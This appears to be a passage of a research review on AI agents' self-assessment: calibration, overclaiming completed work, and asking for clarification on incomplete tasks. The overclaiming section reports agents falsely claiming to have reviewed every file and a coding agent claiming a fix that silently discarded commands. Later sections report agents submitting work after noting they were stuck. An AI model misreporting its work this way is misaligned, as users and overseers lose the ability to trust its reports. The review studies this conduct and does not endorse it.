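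This reversal could occur even if Opus 5 were no better at estimating its own scores. Its programs passed about 97% of the tests, compared with 65% for Opus 4.8. A model that always gave itself 85% would overrate Opus 4.8's programs by 20 points and underrate Opus 5's by 12. The Dunning–Kruger pattern can arise in the same way. On one program, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed about 70%, but their true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

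### How do people compare?

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest comparison between models and people. Both predicted how well they would score at identifying 20 rough sketches, guessed what each one showed, and then estimated their scores.

| | Correct guesses | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
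| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

People misjudged their own scores by an average of 2.95 sketches before the task and 2.36 after it, while ChatGPT-4's average error rose from 1.47 to 3.67. People seem to have learned something about their ability from doing the task, but the models became more overconfident. Cash and colleagues tested the models in 2024, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

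Some models did slightly better than a person in a newer comparison. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including some questions that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), compared with 0.105 for the human tester. The tester was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. Newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 it would have got by picking answers at random and always stating 25% confidence.

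Neither test involved learning an unfamiliar procedure. Barkan and colleagues had no human baseline for their programming tasks, and obtaining one would have been expensive. No study seems to compare people and agents under the same conditions on how honestly they report their work or how well they ask for clarification.

### Reporting unfinished work as finished

Users often read only an agent's report of its work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) checked whether such reports are accurate. They gave 12 models sets of files to review, such as a company's payment software or a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked them to say how they had scoped the review. Every set fit in the model's context. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

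| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 68% of runs, and 80% of the reports on those runs were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed to have read every file missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read them all.

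Each agent's context contained a record of which files it had opened, so it needed no special insight to report correctly. The experiment can't show whether the agents failed to check this record or knew about the gap and hid it. Either way, an agent's statement that it has finished is weak evidence that it has.

False claims are also common in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real programming sessions. In a separate set of claims that agents retracted or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and said the tables would now exist. The user restarted the program and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every command it was supposed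 to run. The agent could have found the mistake by running the program itself.

Models can find many of these false claims when asked to look. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records of the work. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. It scored 93 when it was also given a guide to common kinds of false claim. Similarly, in the CL-bench result, GPT-5.1 could list most of the rules it had been breaking.

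### Asking when instructions are incomplete

Agents are more likely to ask questions when they can't continue than when they might be doing something wrong. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and left out the goal, context or constraints, or made them ambiguous. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions, but only 12.5% when the goal was missing.

When the constraints were missing, agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke at least one of the unstated constraints every time. Agents can't be expected to follow rules they haven't been given, but they can ask before opening sensitive files. The researchers estimated that full answers to the agents' questions would raise the success rate by 24.1 points when goals were missing and 3.2 points when constraints were missing. Given the 76.5% success rate with full instructions, these gains imply that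 agents asked in roughly 30% of runs with a missing goal but only about 4% of runs with missing constraints. An agent knows it is stuck when it has no goal, but it can finish a task without noticing that a constraint is missing.

How often agents asked questions also depended on the surrounding software, or harness. Averaged over the six kinds of incomplete instruction, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three.

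Asking often isn't enough if the questions are poor. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, therefore measure both recall, the share of gaps an agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that address a real gap. They combine the two:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and uncovers four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, which gives it an F1 score of 14.5%.

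Each of the 300 tasks has three to five missing, ambiguous or contradictory details, and the agent can ask a simulated colleague about them. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
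| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

These low success rates are partly due to the study's design. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever solve by guessing, and an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to succeed. Tasks had 3.8 gaps on average, so an agent that found each gap independently 61% of the time would find them all in about 15% of attempts.

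GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, while Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed but carried on. In 45% of the failures in one class, Opus 4.6 wrote that it was stuck but still submitted its work.

### Guessing and declining

Many agents guess instead of asking, and they often guess correctly. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 112 runs in which four models had to choose an item after an ambiguous request. They chose correctly in 78 runs, but in 69 of those they picked the item while at least two interpretations were still possible. A success rate alone therefore can't show that an agent recognised the ambiguity. Guessing may still be reasonable if a wrong choice is easy to undo.

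Some of the newest models ask more questions than others, but not necessarily about what the user left out. On the information tasks in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Across the whole benchmark, the models asked 609 questions, of which 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out and 53% concerned one the user had already stated. Earlier models also differed widely. On the incomplete office tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

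An agent can also decline a task, and the contract experiment directly rewarded this. Some models learned to do it. But training models to reason can make them worse at declining questions that have no answer, according to *AbstentionBench* (2025), which ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite.

### Training models to recognise their limits

More targeted training helps. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers rewarded models for assessing themselves accurately as well as for answering correctly. After this training, the uncertainty the models expressed matched their internal confidence more closely. But a model that expresses its internal confidence accurately is still overconfident if that confidence is too high.

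Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion weights to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a further reward at the end based on the share of gaps it had found. Its recall, precision and success rate all improved on new tasks. Training on either database or software tasks also improved its questions about the other, so it had probably learned something more general than a list of typical questions for one kind of task.

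An agent trained with another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it decided correctly whether to ask 84% of the time. That test covered gaps in the instruction itself, but many gaps appear only once work has begun. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent that has learned to question vague instructions may therefore still miss most of what it needs to ask about.
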